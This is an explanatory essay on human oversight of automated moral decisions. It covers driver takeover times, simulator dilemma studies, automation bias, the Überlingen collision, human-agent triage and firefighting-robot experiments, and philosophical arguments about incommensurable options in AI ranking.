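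Drivers at freeway speeds in heavy traffic typically have about 2 seconds to make a life-or-death decision, according to *Ethical Decision Making Behind the Wheel* (Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues, 2020). That is less than the average takeover time even in the most urgent conditions. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 76 m in 2.72 seconds, and another 37 m if the driver has to put down a phone first. Earlier reviews considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe figure because crashes depend on the slowest drivers, not the average.

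Some of their averages are also probably too favourable, because they exclude participants who never responded and include many who had practised. Practice made participants about a second faster the second time. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) warns that takeover times can differ substantially in real cars.

The danger can continue after the driver touches the brake. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied recordings from real roads, where drivers often take over without an alert. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to meet if their speeds did not change, was lower in the five seconds after the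 takeover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the time to collision was shortest, on average, about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

This is partly because of how Wang and Zhou selected the cases, since a gap that is still closing will keep closing for a moment. But these drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. In all the takeovers that involved braking or steering, about two thirds of drivers had begun to act before the automation switched off. A driver who looks up from a phone would presumably need longer to regain a safe distance.

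In the low-altitude version of the drone example, the supervisor has 1.5 seconds, less than an average driver needs to touch a pedal in an emergency. When the reserve battery provides 3 minutes, the supervisor has time to react but could still decide too late, because people tend to use whatever time is available. A supervisor who sees "3 minutes remaining" may spend more than two minutes deciding, and by then the drone can no longer reach the river. The alert should therefore show a separate deadline for each landing place.

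### Two seconds to choose

Samuel and colleagues tested whether drivers can make a moral choice in 2 seconds. Thirty-two participants drove a full-size car in a simulator at 45 mph through fog. Just before a crosswalk, the screen repeatedly went black to simulate a driver's glances at something inside the car. Five pedestrians then appeared ahead, 2 seconds from impact, too close for braking to help.

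For 16 of the drivers, one pedestrian was approaching from the left, so swerving left would kill one person instead of five. Only 43% swerved, and the rest drove on into the five. Samuel and colleagues compare this with a virtual-reality experiment in which 89% of participants diverted a trolley from five people to one. They conclude that 2 seconds is too short for drivers to make the choice they would make with more time.

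The other 16 drivers faced the same five pedestrians, but the lane to their left was empty. Swerving would have harmed nobody, yet only 10 drivers (62.5%) swerved. The other six hit the five pedestrians, which is hard to explain as a moral preference. They probably reacted too slowly or froze.

Seven of 16 drivers swerved when swerving would kill one person, and ten of 16 swerved when it would kill nobody. Reluctance to hit the single pedestrian can explain at most that difference of three drivers, which could easily be chance. So the experiment is good evidence that drivers fail to act within 2 seconds, but weak evidence about how they weigh one life against five.

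The drivers also had little time to move the car. Samuel and colleagues cite a typical time of 1.5 seconds to perceive a hazard and respond, which at 45 mph leaves about 10 m in which to change lanes. The researchers did not measure steering or braking, so we do not know how many of those who hit the five were trying to avoid them. They had also told all the drivers to stay in the right-hand lane, so a driver who followed that instruction for half a second too long would count as having driven straight on.

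People who are ready to intervene may behave differently. Kaul and Yamani's *Ethics or Self-Preservation?* describes an online experiment in which participants watched a simulated automated car and intervened if they thought it should change lanes. With five bollards ahead, they intervened about 96% of the time, whether the other lane was empty or contained one bollard. Kaul and Yamani suggest that drivers may respond randomly under pressure. But someone trying to hit as few bollards as possible would also intervene in both cases, so the result does not show that people ignored what was in the other lane. It does suggest that people do not always freeze when they are waiting for something to happen and steering around bollards.

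### Behaviour and considered judgement

To show that pressure makes people act against their own values, researchers need to know what each person would choose on reflection, rather than assume that everyone would save the larger number of people.

*Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* (Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, 2019) describes an experiment in which 16 drivers aged 30 to 55 spent 10 to 15 minutes on an uneventful simulated drive. Then a truck pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus into their lane, and their brakes stopped working. They could hit the truck head-on, swerve right into barriers or swerve left into the bus. Afterwards they watched a video of the scenario and said which response they thought was the most ethical.

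In the interviews, 11 people (68.75%) chose a response that would spare the bus, but only seven (43.75%) had spared it while driving. Half the drivers had done what they later called the most ethical thing.

With only 16 drivers, the drop from 11 to seven was not statistically significant. Comparing what each driver said with what they did is more informative. The two matched for 50% of drivers, and we would expect about 48% to match by chance, given how many chose each option. The sample is too small to rule out that their values had some influence, but there is no sign that they did.

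The drivers may not have been making a moral choice. None of them described the crash as one, and Pradhan and colleagues are not sure the drivers noticed the school bus. A driver who swerves left to avoid a truck without seeing the bus has not decided that the children matter less.

Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025) used a similar scenario in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* to test whether a longer look at the situation helps. Their 31 students spared the bus in 44% of cases when they saw the oncoming vehicles from 4 seconds away, 74% from 5 seconds and 61% from 7 seconds. However, the dangerous vehicle always pulled out 2 seconds before impact, so the students had more time to look around but no more time to respond.

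Which vehicle pulled out also varied. When the truck pulled out from behind the bus, a student could spare the bus by turning right or driving straight ahead into the truck. When the bus pulled out from behind the truck, driving straight ahead meant hitting the bus, and turning left towards the truck minimised harm.

| Time in view | Truck pulls out | Bus pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 65% spared the bus | 23% spared the bus |
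| 5 seconds | 84% | 65% |
| 7 seconds | 90% | 32% |

On average, the students spared the bus in 80% of cases when the truck pulled out and in 40% when the bus did. When they swerved, they went right about twice as often as left, a natural habit where traffic drives on the right. Wang and colleagues suggest that students may also have cared less about the bus because it was a city bus with no visible passengers. But much of the difference probably arose because a student who always froze or always turned right would spare the bus in one arrangement but not in the other, regardless of any moral preference.

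Designers should therefore be careful when they use crash behaviour to decide what an automated car ought to do, because they might mistake a habit of turning right for a moral judgement and copy it. Samuel and colleagues propose that software might instead make the choice drivers would make if they had more time. This proposal supports a fixed ordering if drivers would agree on that choice.

*The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* describes a psychological theory that harm-minimising choices require deliberate thought, while intuition favours rules such as "do not harm anyone". If so, a hurried person should follow such rules more often. The driving experiments hardly test this, because they do not separate obeying a rule from failing to turn the wheel. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which people made fewer harm-minimising choices under less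 time pressure, so the theory may not hold in general.

### Accepting the machine's answer

An alert often comes with a recommendation. This saves time, but it may cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal even when it is wrong.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports an online experiment that varied whether people saw an AI's advice before or after making their own decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were faster and overrelied on it more often, but were about as accurate as the others. The same pattern appeared without time pressure.

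Automation bias can therefore occur even when people have enough time. With two minutes, the drone's supervisor could check the software's recommendation, but might not. The operator could ask the supervisor to choose a landing place before showing them the recommendation. This would take some seconds, which is a minor delay in a two-minute window but a serious one if the supervisor has only ten seconds.

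*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) separates bias from slowness in a similar way. Its participants, who included cadets at the US Military Academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After answering, they saw a recommendation that could be right or wrong and came with high or low confidence. If a participant switched from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation, the advice was probably the cause, because they had already answered correctly in time.

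The form of the advice also matters. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Rovira and colleagues with highly reliable automation. When the automation was wrong, people made more errors if it had recommended a decision than if it had only supplied information. A supervisor may therefore use more of their own judgement when shown a map of which roofs are occupied than when given the message "Land on the roof".

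A moral dilemma may have no correct answer, unlike identifying an aircraft. Salatino and colleagues designed a task to study moral choices, in which 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy acted as drone operators. The cadets saw a grid with groups of allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. Five allies would die if they spared the enemy, but an attack might kill allies nearby. The system either gave them no help, gave them information about the enemy and the risk, or made a recommendation.

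Salatino and colleagues expected cadets to attack more often, and to feel less responsible, as the system did more. They based this partly on a flight-simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, in which participants' sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action, fell as automation increased. Experimenters can measure this feeling indirectly by asking how much time passed between an action and its result, because the interval seems shorter to people who feel they caused the result.

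A recommendation that makes a supervisor feel less responsible does not necessarily make them less accountable. But it would defeat part of the alert's purpose, which is to have somebody knowingly take responsibility for the landing.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) adds a deadline to simulated strikes of this kind. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with or without advice from an AI. The researchers predicted that the shorter deadline would make them rely too much on the advice. Because the experiment varies both the deadline and the advice, it can show whether their effects reinforce each other, which separate experiments on each could not.

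It is harder to say when following advice on a moral choice is a mistake. *Split-Second Decisions* used military officers as a point of comparison. Five officers judged 128 possible strikes and found 55 of them morally demanding. Five others then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers kept 15 cases in which at least one officer would. The officers chose to attack 20% of the time. If that figure refers to the 15 selected cases, exactly one of the five officers chose to attack in each, because every selected case had at least one who would. In that case, the choices were hard in the sense that officers disagreed, but most officers opposed attacking. A participant who attacks because an AI recommended it is probably doing what most officers would not, though the officers could be wrong.

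### Two orders over Lake Constance

People can also receive two contradictory alerts. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had TCAS, a system that detects other traffic and tells pilots to climb or descend.

The times come from the German accident bureau's report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and from an account by the journalist David Learmount:

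- About 43 seconds before the collision, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend.
- About 36 seconds before, TCAS told the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.
- About 29 seconds before, the controller repeated the order to descend.
- About 13 seconds before, the Boeing's crew told the controller that they were descending because of TCAS.
- About 8 seconds before, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

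Both crews reacted quickly. The Boeing's pilots switched off the autopilot about 2 seconds after the TCAS command to descend, and the Tupolev's pilots obeyed the controller within 7 seconds. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They followed the controller, but in this case the TCAS command was correct.

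TCAS used information that the controller didn't have. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the units on two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The Boeing's unit instructed its crew to descend, which relied on the Tupolev climbing. The Tupolev descended too, so the Boeing's crew flew towards it by following the instruction, as they were supposed to.

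The planes would probably have avoided colliding if the Tupolev had either descended while the Boeing stayed level or climbed while the Boeing descended. The danger came from combining the two plans, so pilots needed a rule about which instruction took priority.

The BFU found that International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) regulations at the time were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also criticised the Swiss air navigation service for letting one controller work alone at night while the other rested. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, points out that under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS over a controller. He also describes a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, after a trainee controller gave one of two airliners an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

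According to the BFU report, as FlightGlobal quotes it, the design of TCAS allows pilots only to follow such an instruction. ICAO later stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them something else, unless following TCAS would endanger the aircraft. Once they report that they are following TCAS, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they report that the conflict is over.

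This rule, a fixed ordering of commands, works well partly because the pilots have very little to do. TCAS selects one simple manoeuvre and allows them 5 seconds to begin it. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews respond. Drivers in the simulator experiments had much less time, and they also had to identify the options and choose between them. So 5 seconds can be enough to carry out an instruction even though it would be too short to resolve a dilemma.

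The same precedence would not suit every alert. A TCAS manoeuvre, like an Auto GCAS recovery, normally harms nobody. If the drone's supervisor always had to accept the landing place the software recommended, there would be no reason to ask for a human decision. If the supervisor's command always took precedence, a late change of mind could turn the drone away from the roof when it no longer had enough power to reach the river. The operator might therefore let the supervisor overrule the software only while the supervisor's chosen landing place is still within reach, and would have to explain this limit to the supervisor before the first flight.

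## What happens when people and machines share moral decisions

The experiments on takeovers and advice show how people cope with an alert, but not whether the outcome would have been better if the machine had decided or the person and the machine had divided the work. To find out, researchers have to put the same people through similar dilemmas under each arrangement. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at TNO, did this with a simulated hospital. A group based mainly at Delft University of Technology compared two degrees of sharing in a simulated fire.

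### Three intensive-care beds

The hospital experiment took place in February 2021, when many people feared that Dutch hospitals would soon run out of beds for COVID-19 patients. Twenty-one participants without medical training played a doctor who decided where each patient went. They had three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment. Each round had 16 patients, more of them severely ill than intensive care could hold. Patients kept arriving, and those who waited too long could get worse or die.

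The participants had a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines, and the researchers told them to use their own judgement where the guidelines gave no clear answer. Each participant completed four rounds:

- **Alone.** The participant decided about every patient without help.
- **With advice.** A software agent showed figures from earlier patients and recommended a decision, but the participant decided.
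- **Dividing the patients.** The participant and the agent each dealt with some of the patients. The agent passed patients to the participant if their cases were too similar for it to separate, and alerted the participant when the right kind of bed had run out.
- **Instructing the agent.** The agent decided about every patient, using values that the participant had stated beforehand, and the participant could only watch.

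In the last round, the participant was off the loop and the agent followed a small fixed ordering.

### From a few answers to a rule

After the first round, each participant answered between four and eight questions. The software asked whether a patient's age, gender, family situation and profession should count when intensive-care beds are scarce. After each "yes", it asked which group should have priority. It then built the answers into a formula:

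triage score = severity + (fitness + age + profession + gender + family) / 5

Severity is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Each term in the brackets lies between −1 and +1. A patient with a score of 3 or more goes to intensive care, one with at least 2 but less than 3 goes to the ward, and the rest go home. If no bed of the right kind is free, the patient gets the next level of care down.

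If a participant did not want age or profession to count, the agent used the guidelines' values for that factor, which favoured younger patients and health workers infected on duty. Gender and family situation counted only if the participant wanted them to.

Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who would favour older patients, women, married people and care workers. A single male librarian aged 28 and a married female nurse aged 62 both arrive with moderate symptoms and low fitness.

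| | Librarian | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Profession | −1 | +1 |
| Gender | −1 | +1 |
| Family | −1 | +1 |
| Triage score | 2 − 4/5 = 1.2 | 2 + 3/5 = 2.6 |
| Care | Home | Ward |

The participant chose the direction of each preference but not its strength. The designers decided that gender could count for as much as fitness and chose the cut-offs between levels of care.

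Those choices can matter more than the participant would expect. Suppose a participant wants women to have priority and has no other preferences. A 28-year-old man of average fitness with moderate symptoms gets +0.5 for age and −1 for gender, so he scores 1.9 and goes home. A woman with the same details scores 2.3 and gets a ward bed. Under the published cut-offs, the man goes home even if all six ward beds are empty, although the participant had answered a question about scarce intensive-care beds.

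An earlier rule, from *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), would have kept the patient in hospital. Under that rule, each preference moved the score by 0.25 and a ward bed required only 1.5, so he would have scored 1.75, enough for a bed. His treatment therefore depends on which set of cut-offs is used, and no participant chose either set.

### What changed between the rounds

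Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest when participants and the agent divided the patients, and second highest when participants received advice. Compliance did not differ significantly between the agent deciding everything and participants working alone. Significantly more patients survived with advice or divided work than when the agent decided everything or participants worked alone.

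Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that teams did better when a person had direct influence over the decisions. The results fit that conclusion but have other possible explanations. Each arrangement had its own series of 16 patients, and one series may have been easier, although the researchers made them similar. Participants always worked alone first, so practice may account for some of the later improvement. Practice can't explain why the agent did worse on its own than with a person, because the order of the other three rounds was random.

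The measure of compliance is also rough. One experienced ambulance nurse judged in advance which decisions would comply with the guidelines for each patient, without knowing how many beds would be free. Perfect compliance was impossible because there were too few beds for the severely ill. A participant who sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, to save the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker, could count as breaking the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues think many participants planned ahead like this and so complied better overall, but the experiment could not test whether they did.

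The agent could not plan ahead in this way, so it gave a free bed to any patient whose score was high enough, even if sicker patients were likely to arrive soon. It could also lose marks for obeying its participant. If the participant favoured older patients, the agent did too, even though the guidelines favoured the young.

The comparison therefore shows that people with some help did better than this particular rule. A rule that held back the last intensive-care bed might also have done better. People who favour a fixed ordering want those who set it to deliberate for months, test it in simulation and revise it, but these participants answered a few questions once and never saw what the rule would do before it took over.

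The survival figures are also limited by the model of patients' health that produced them. The researchers wrote it for the simulation and do not claim that it is medically valid, so a decision that saved a patient in the model might not save one in a hospital.

### Felt control and moral load

According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control when they received advice or the work was divided. In the questionnaire, however, their sense of control did not differ significantly between the four rounds. Their satisfaction with decisions that the researchers showed them again afterwards did not differ significantly either.

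This is odd, because participants had no influence once the agent was deciding everything. The reason may be that the questions covered whether participants could keep an overview, felt time pressure, made appropriate choices and distributed care well, but not whether they could change what the agent did. Someone who watched the agent fill the beds sensibly could answer every question positively without having had any control.

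Moral load is the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Participants reported less of it when the agent decided everything than in any other round. They also liked that round less and found it less believable. The lower load could benefit a doctor who would otherwise make distressing choices all day. But one reason to alert a person is so that somebody takes the choice seriously, and less moral load may mean that nobody did. Some of the drop is also automatic, because two of the four statements used to measure moral load were about reluctance to make one's choices or discomfort with them, and participants made no choices in that round.

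The researchers also scored each decision by whether it matched the participant's stated values, from −1 for a conflict to +1 for a match. The averages were all close to zero:

| Alone | With advice | Patients divided | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |

Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questions were too abstract to reveal what people really valued. That may be true, but it can't explain the last figure, because in that round the agent applied the stated values by formula. A good measure should have shown agreement even if the participant had answered carelessly.

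The scoring method probably contributed to this. If a participant favoured married people, sending a married patient home counted as a conflict, even if the patient had only mild symptoms and needed no bed. The score therefore partly measured how ill the favoured patients were. We can learn almost nothing from these results about which arrangement best follows a person's values.

### What health professionals noticed

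Van der Waa and colleagues had already tried the same three kinds of teamwork in November 2020, with seven people who had experience of health care. The researchers asked participants to think aloud during the task and interviewed them afterwards. Seven people are too few to measure an effect, but the interviews revealed things that the later questionnaire did not.

All seven were uncomfortable when the agent decided everything, and stressed that they could not overrule it. None felt that stating their values beforehand had given them control, although some thought the agent was following those values. They also felt less responsible for the patients than in the other rounds. This is a problem for Devitt's advance control directive, which depends on a commander accepting responsibility for what a system does later. But they had stated their values in a short questionnaire, which is much weaker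 preparation than Devitt proposes, and a commander who had spent weeks on a directive might feel differently.

Five of the seven ranked advice first, mainly because they felt they had complete control over the decisions. Yet when a recommendation differed from their own opinion, many of them took it as a sign to change their mind. They assumed that the advice represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

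The researchers had asked ten non-experts, not other doctors, to assign care to the same patients with no limit on beds, and the agent recommended the most popular answer that was still available. So people with medical experience changed their decisions to match lay opinions that did not account for the shortage, and still reported adequate control. People can evidently feel a high degree of control even when a machine strongly influences the result.

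When the agent divided the patients between itself and the professionals, five of the seven professionals found it hard to keep an overview, because they could no longer use the beds it filled. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, which took up much of the time they should have saved. The other two trusted the agent and concentrated on their own patients. All seven valued being able to overrule how the agent divided the work.

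The agents also offered explanations to help people decide when to trust them. The professionals approved of these afterwards but seldom read them during the task. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Several suggested replacing the text with pictures.

### Passing on the sensitive decisions

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, propose that a robot should estimate how morally sensitive each decision is, pass the sensitive ones to a human operator and make the rest itself. The operator could take back any decision. This would spare the operator many trivial alerts. But the robot may wrongly class a decision as trivial, and an operator with too much or too little to do may not notice.

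The same three researchers tested this arrangement a year later. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, recruited 72 participants, mostly graduates under 35. Each supervised a simulated firefighting robot that searched 14 offices for victims in a burning building. Four kinds of decision came up:

- whether to keep searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire;
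- whether to put out a fire first or evacuate the victims near it;
- whether to send in firefighters to find the source of the fire;
- whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured person.

To estimate moral sensitivity, the researchers first asked expert firefighters which facts mattered most for each kind of decision. They then described various situations to 54 people, who rated them from 0 (not morally sensitive) to 6 (extremely morally sensitive). From 1,153 ratings, the researchers derived a separate linear formula for each kind of decision. The one for rescuing a critically injured person is:

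M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the predicted sensitivity and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. Otherwise each is 0.

The raters also said how comfortable they would be if the robot made each decision. On average, they became uncomfortable when a decision's sensitivity rose above about 4.2. The researchers built two robots with thresholds on either side of that figure. The less autonomous robot passed decisions rated above 3.5 to a human, and the more autonomous one passed on only those above 5.0.

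Suppose the temperature is above the safety threshold, the victim is far from the source of the fire, and the building may collapse in 40 minutes. The sensitivity is 6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47, so the less autonomous robot asks its supervisor whether to send firefighters in, while the more autonomous one decides for itself. If only the time to collapse changes, the less autonomous robot starts asking at about 59 minutes and the more autonomous one at about 29.

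The formula thus makes a decision more likely to reach the supervisor as time runs out. That did little harm in the simulation, where 29 minutes on the building's clock took almost 3 real minutes. A drone that used such a formula might send its alert only after the time to decide had passed, unless its designers also made it check how much time was left.

High sensitivity also doesn't mean that more lives are at stake. In the formula for switching tactics, one victim adds 4.63 to the sensitivity and several victims add 4.65. The raters apparently thought a decision was morally sensitive if it affected anybody. This may be a reasonable way to decide when to involve a human, but it would be a poor way to rank harms.

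### Who noticed the difference

Each participant worked with both robots. The less autonomous one left 71% of the decisions to the participant and the more autonomous one left 19%, yet only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. A supervisor who doesn't notice that a machine has started making most of the decisions is unlikely to catch the few it should have left to a human.

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being more involved to giving the robot more autonomy. Of the 38 participants who noticed the difference between the robots, 22 preferred the less autonomous one, 11 preferred the other and five had no preference. The 22 are a majority of those who noticed but less than a third of all participants. The results from the whole group are better evidence, since participants overruled the less autonomous robot's division of the work less often and said they agreed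 with it more.

Participants also rated the less autonomous robot as more ethical and sincere, by 5.81 to 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 7. They did not rate it as significantly more competent.

The researchers also calculated a score for meaningful human control, which averaged 51% for the less autonomous robot and 47% for the more autonomous one. Each participant's score was the lowest of five measures, including how much control they felt they had, their answers to quizzes about the fire and the robot, and how often they intervened correctly.

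Part of that small gap comes from how the researchers defined a correct intervention. They thought people should take back any decision the robot had kept with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. Only the more autonomous robot kept such decisions, so only its supervisors could be scored as wrong for not taking them back. Correct intervention was the lowest measure in 19% of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1% with the less autonomous one.

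On average, participants took back only 27% of those decisions. If 4.2 is the right limit, they missed nearly three-quarters of the decisions they should have made themselves. But the limit reflects the average comfort of 54 other people, so a participant who deliberately left a decision to the robot would still count as having missed it. The figure does show that people may leave a power to overrule largely unused, although the health professionals valued it highly.

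### Showing the consequences

The researchers also varied what the robot displayed when it kept a decision or passed it on. All participants saw the situation, the options and the predicted sensitivity, and one group saw nothing more. A second group saw how much each fact, such as the temperature, had contributed to the prediction. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written in advance.

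People who saw the consequences took more decisions back from the robot. With the more autonomous robot, they took decisions back increasingly often once the sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such increase. One participant who had seen the consequences explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

The overall effect was small, and the display did not significantly change trust or the score for human control. Still, the result suggests that it may be useful for an alert to describe the consequences of each option. A drone's supervisor who sees "roof: may injure tenants; river: blood lost" may think about the choice more than one who sees "sensitivity 4.6". But designers have to write those consequences beforehand, and a supervisor may overlook any they leave out, such as contamination of the drinking water.

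The experiment can't show whether people made better decisions when they took them back from the robot. Neither the robot's autonomy nor its explanations changed how many victims the teams rescued. The researchers designed the task so that nearly everyone would succeed, and most participants rescued every victim. Firefighters also turned back automatically when conditions were too dangerous, so a reckless order never killed them, though it could in a real fire.

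Trust and agreement don't show whether sharing a decision leads to better outcomes. A participant may trust a robot because it asks often, even if the participant's answers are no better than what the robot would have chosen alone. Only the triage experiment found differences in outcomes, and those depended on an invented model of health.

### When nobody answers

In the triage simulation, a patient received no care while waiting for the participant's decision and could die if the answer was slow. Neither triage study describes a time limit after which the agent would take over the patient. Some of the health professionals found ways to avoid this delay, including one who deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would receive care sooner.

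Verhagen and colleagues do not report what their robot did if a participant failed to answer. One clue comes from Pandeva's *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (2024), a bachelor's thesis that two of them supervised and that appears to use the same simulated fire. When the robot in that study passed a decision to a human, its message included the words "Take as much time as you need."

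If the robot in the 2025 experiment worked in the same way, it presumably waited while the time limit in the building kept running. In that case, participants had a deadline for the whole mission but not for each decision, whereas the drone's supervisor has a separate deadline for each landing place. To test whether people can share that kind of choice with software, researchers would need a simulation in which the options expire one by one and the drone acts by itself if the supervisor doesn't respond.

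## Whether harms can be ranked before the event

A drone that has to act when nobody answers needs a ranking of its landing places. Programmers can write any ranking into ETHAN or NASA's moral compass, but there may be no correct one. If injuring a tenant is neither worse than losing the blood, nor less bad, nor equally bad, a program that ranks one above the other is incorrect.

Completeness is the assumption that for any two options A and B, either A is better, B is better, or the two are equally good. ETHAN's ranking of principles assumes completeness. So does Goodall's formula, because either two totals are equal or one is lower. Completeness fails when two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's options on a par are incommensurable in this sense.

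### Neither better nor equal

The usual example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to avenge him and fight forces he considered evil. But his mother lived with him, and he was her one consolation. He could be sure of helping her if he stayed, but if he joined the Free French forces he might achieve very little.

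Suppose the student finds neither option better. They could still be equally good, like two identical banknotes. Philosophers use the small improvement test to rule this out:

1. Suppose that joining (A) and staying (B) are equally good.
2. Improve A slightly, for example by giving the student a post where he can do a little more against the Nazis. This option, A+, is better than A.
3. If A and B are equally good, A+ must be better than B.
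4. But the student knows about the improvement and still does not find A+ better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

If two banknotes are worth the same, adding a coin to one makes it the better choice. The hospital's staff could apply the same test to the drone. If they cannot choose between landing on the roof and landing in the river, and still cannot choose when the risk to the tenants falls from 5% to 4.9%, they do not regard the two landings as equally bad.

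The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two main objections to the test's conclusion. One is that the student doesn't know which option is better. The other, which John Broome has defended, is that "better" is a vague word like "bald". For some people, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and for some pairs of options, it may be neither true nor false that one is better.

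In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, the philosopher Kangyu Wang (2025) answers the first objection by saying that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. That seems right, though Wang supports it only by appealing to intuition. If designers are merely ignorant of the correct ranking, more research might find it. But if the comparison is vague or the options are incommensurable, no study will find one, and somebody has to decide what the drone should do without a ranking.

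Incommensurability also affects fewer cases than one might expect. Wang stresses that it is a relation between particular options and does not follow just because the values at stake differ in kind. A patient's need for blood is very different from the safety of a crowd, but losing one replaceable bag of blood is clearly less bad than killing fifty people. An ordering can rank such pairs correctly even if there is no correct ranking of the roof and the river.

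### What an optimiser cannot tell apart

Wang mainly criticises software that optimises, meaning that it searches for the option with the best result on some measure. He argues that such software has an "Identification Problem" because it cannot distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones.

The most common method is a weighted sum like Goodall's. It gives each option a single number, so either one option wins or the options tie exactly. The program cannot report that two options are unequal but neither is better.

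Another method, Pareto optimisation, does not score each option with a single number. It discards every option that some other option matches or beats on all counts, and lists the rest. For the drone, it would discard the road, because the roof puts people at less risk and also saves the blood. It would keep both the roof, which saves the blood, and the river, which spares the tenants. However, the choice between listed options is not necessarily hard. Wang points out that the method would also list both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each does better on one count. It would also list two options that someone considers equally good.

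A learning system's own uncertainty is no better a signal. If the system gives two actions a probability of 50% each, they may be equally good, or it may lack information.

Language models are a more difficult case for Wang, because they can explain at length why the student's choice is hard. He replies that a language model predicts text and does not weigh the options. This is debatable now that such models carry out long tasks as agents, but the answer may not matter to a drone's supervisor. If a model reliably flagged the choices that well-informed people find hard, the flag would be useful whatever went on inside the model.

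Wang accepts that training could in principle produce such a model, but doubts that anyone could collect the data. If supervisors chose the roof in 60 emergencies and the river in 40, the log would not show which of them preferred the place they chose and which picked one only because they had to. Asking them would help only if they could tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, which takes some philosophical training. A few experts could label the cases instead, but they would not represent everyone whom the drone might harm.

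Wang's other difficulty, the "Resolution Problem", would remain even if a system could flag hard choices. He defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. People do this partly by reconsidering what they want. If Sartre's student thinks it over and decides to fight, he changes who he is, which tossing a coin would not do. According to Wang, existing AI systems cannot revise their own objectives this way, so they can only pick an option, at random or by applying some weight. He is unsure whether we should want them to do more, since a machine that revised its own objectives might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

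In an emergency, the first problem seems more serious than the second. The hospital wants the drone to land and doesn't need it to develop a new character. But it would help the supervisor to know whether the software chose the roof because it was clearly better or because of one disputed weight.

### Wang's quarrel with Chang

Chang thinks a machine should stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. Wang agrees with her that current systems cannot recognise such choices, but makes four criticisms of how she applies her theory to AI:

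- She does not specify which systems she means, although a chatbot that gives advice differs greatly from software that steers a car.
- She does not explain why machines need to recognise hard choices, when people have long relied on simpler programs that could not.
- She defines hard choices by the reasons for each option, and Wang thinks no machine responds to reasons.
- She offers no constructive proposal.

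The last criticism does not apply to Chang's 2025 draft, in which a hiring system reports a hard choice and then adjusts its weights to match the committee's commitment. The third criticism also seems weak, because the tenants' safety and the patient's need are reasons for the people who set up the drone. A choice between them can be hard for those people whether or not the drone responds to reasons.

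The second criticism is stronger, and Wang partly answers it himself. He thinks we would distrust a person in the student's position who felt no difficulty, and that we may come to distrust machines for the same reason. He also thinks most moral outlooks include several values with no precise exchange rate between them. Experts could agree about everything, including how to combine those values, and still accept several different sets of weights. A machine with only one set would then treat the choice of weights as settled, even though the experts agree that it is open.

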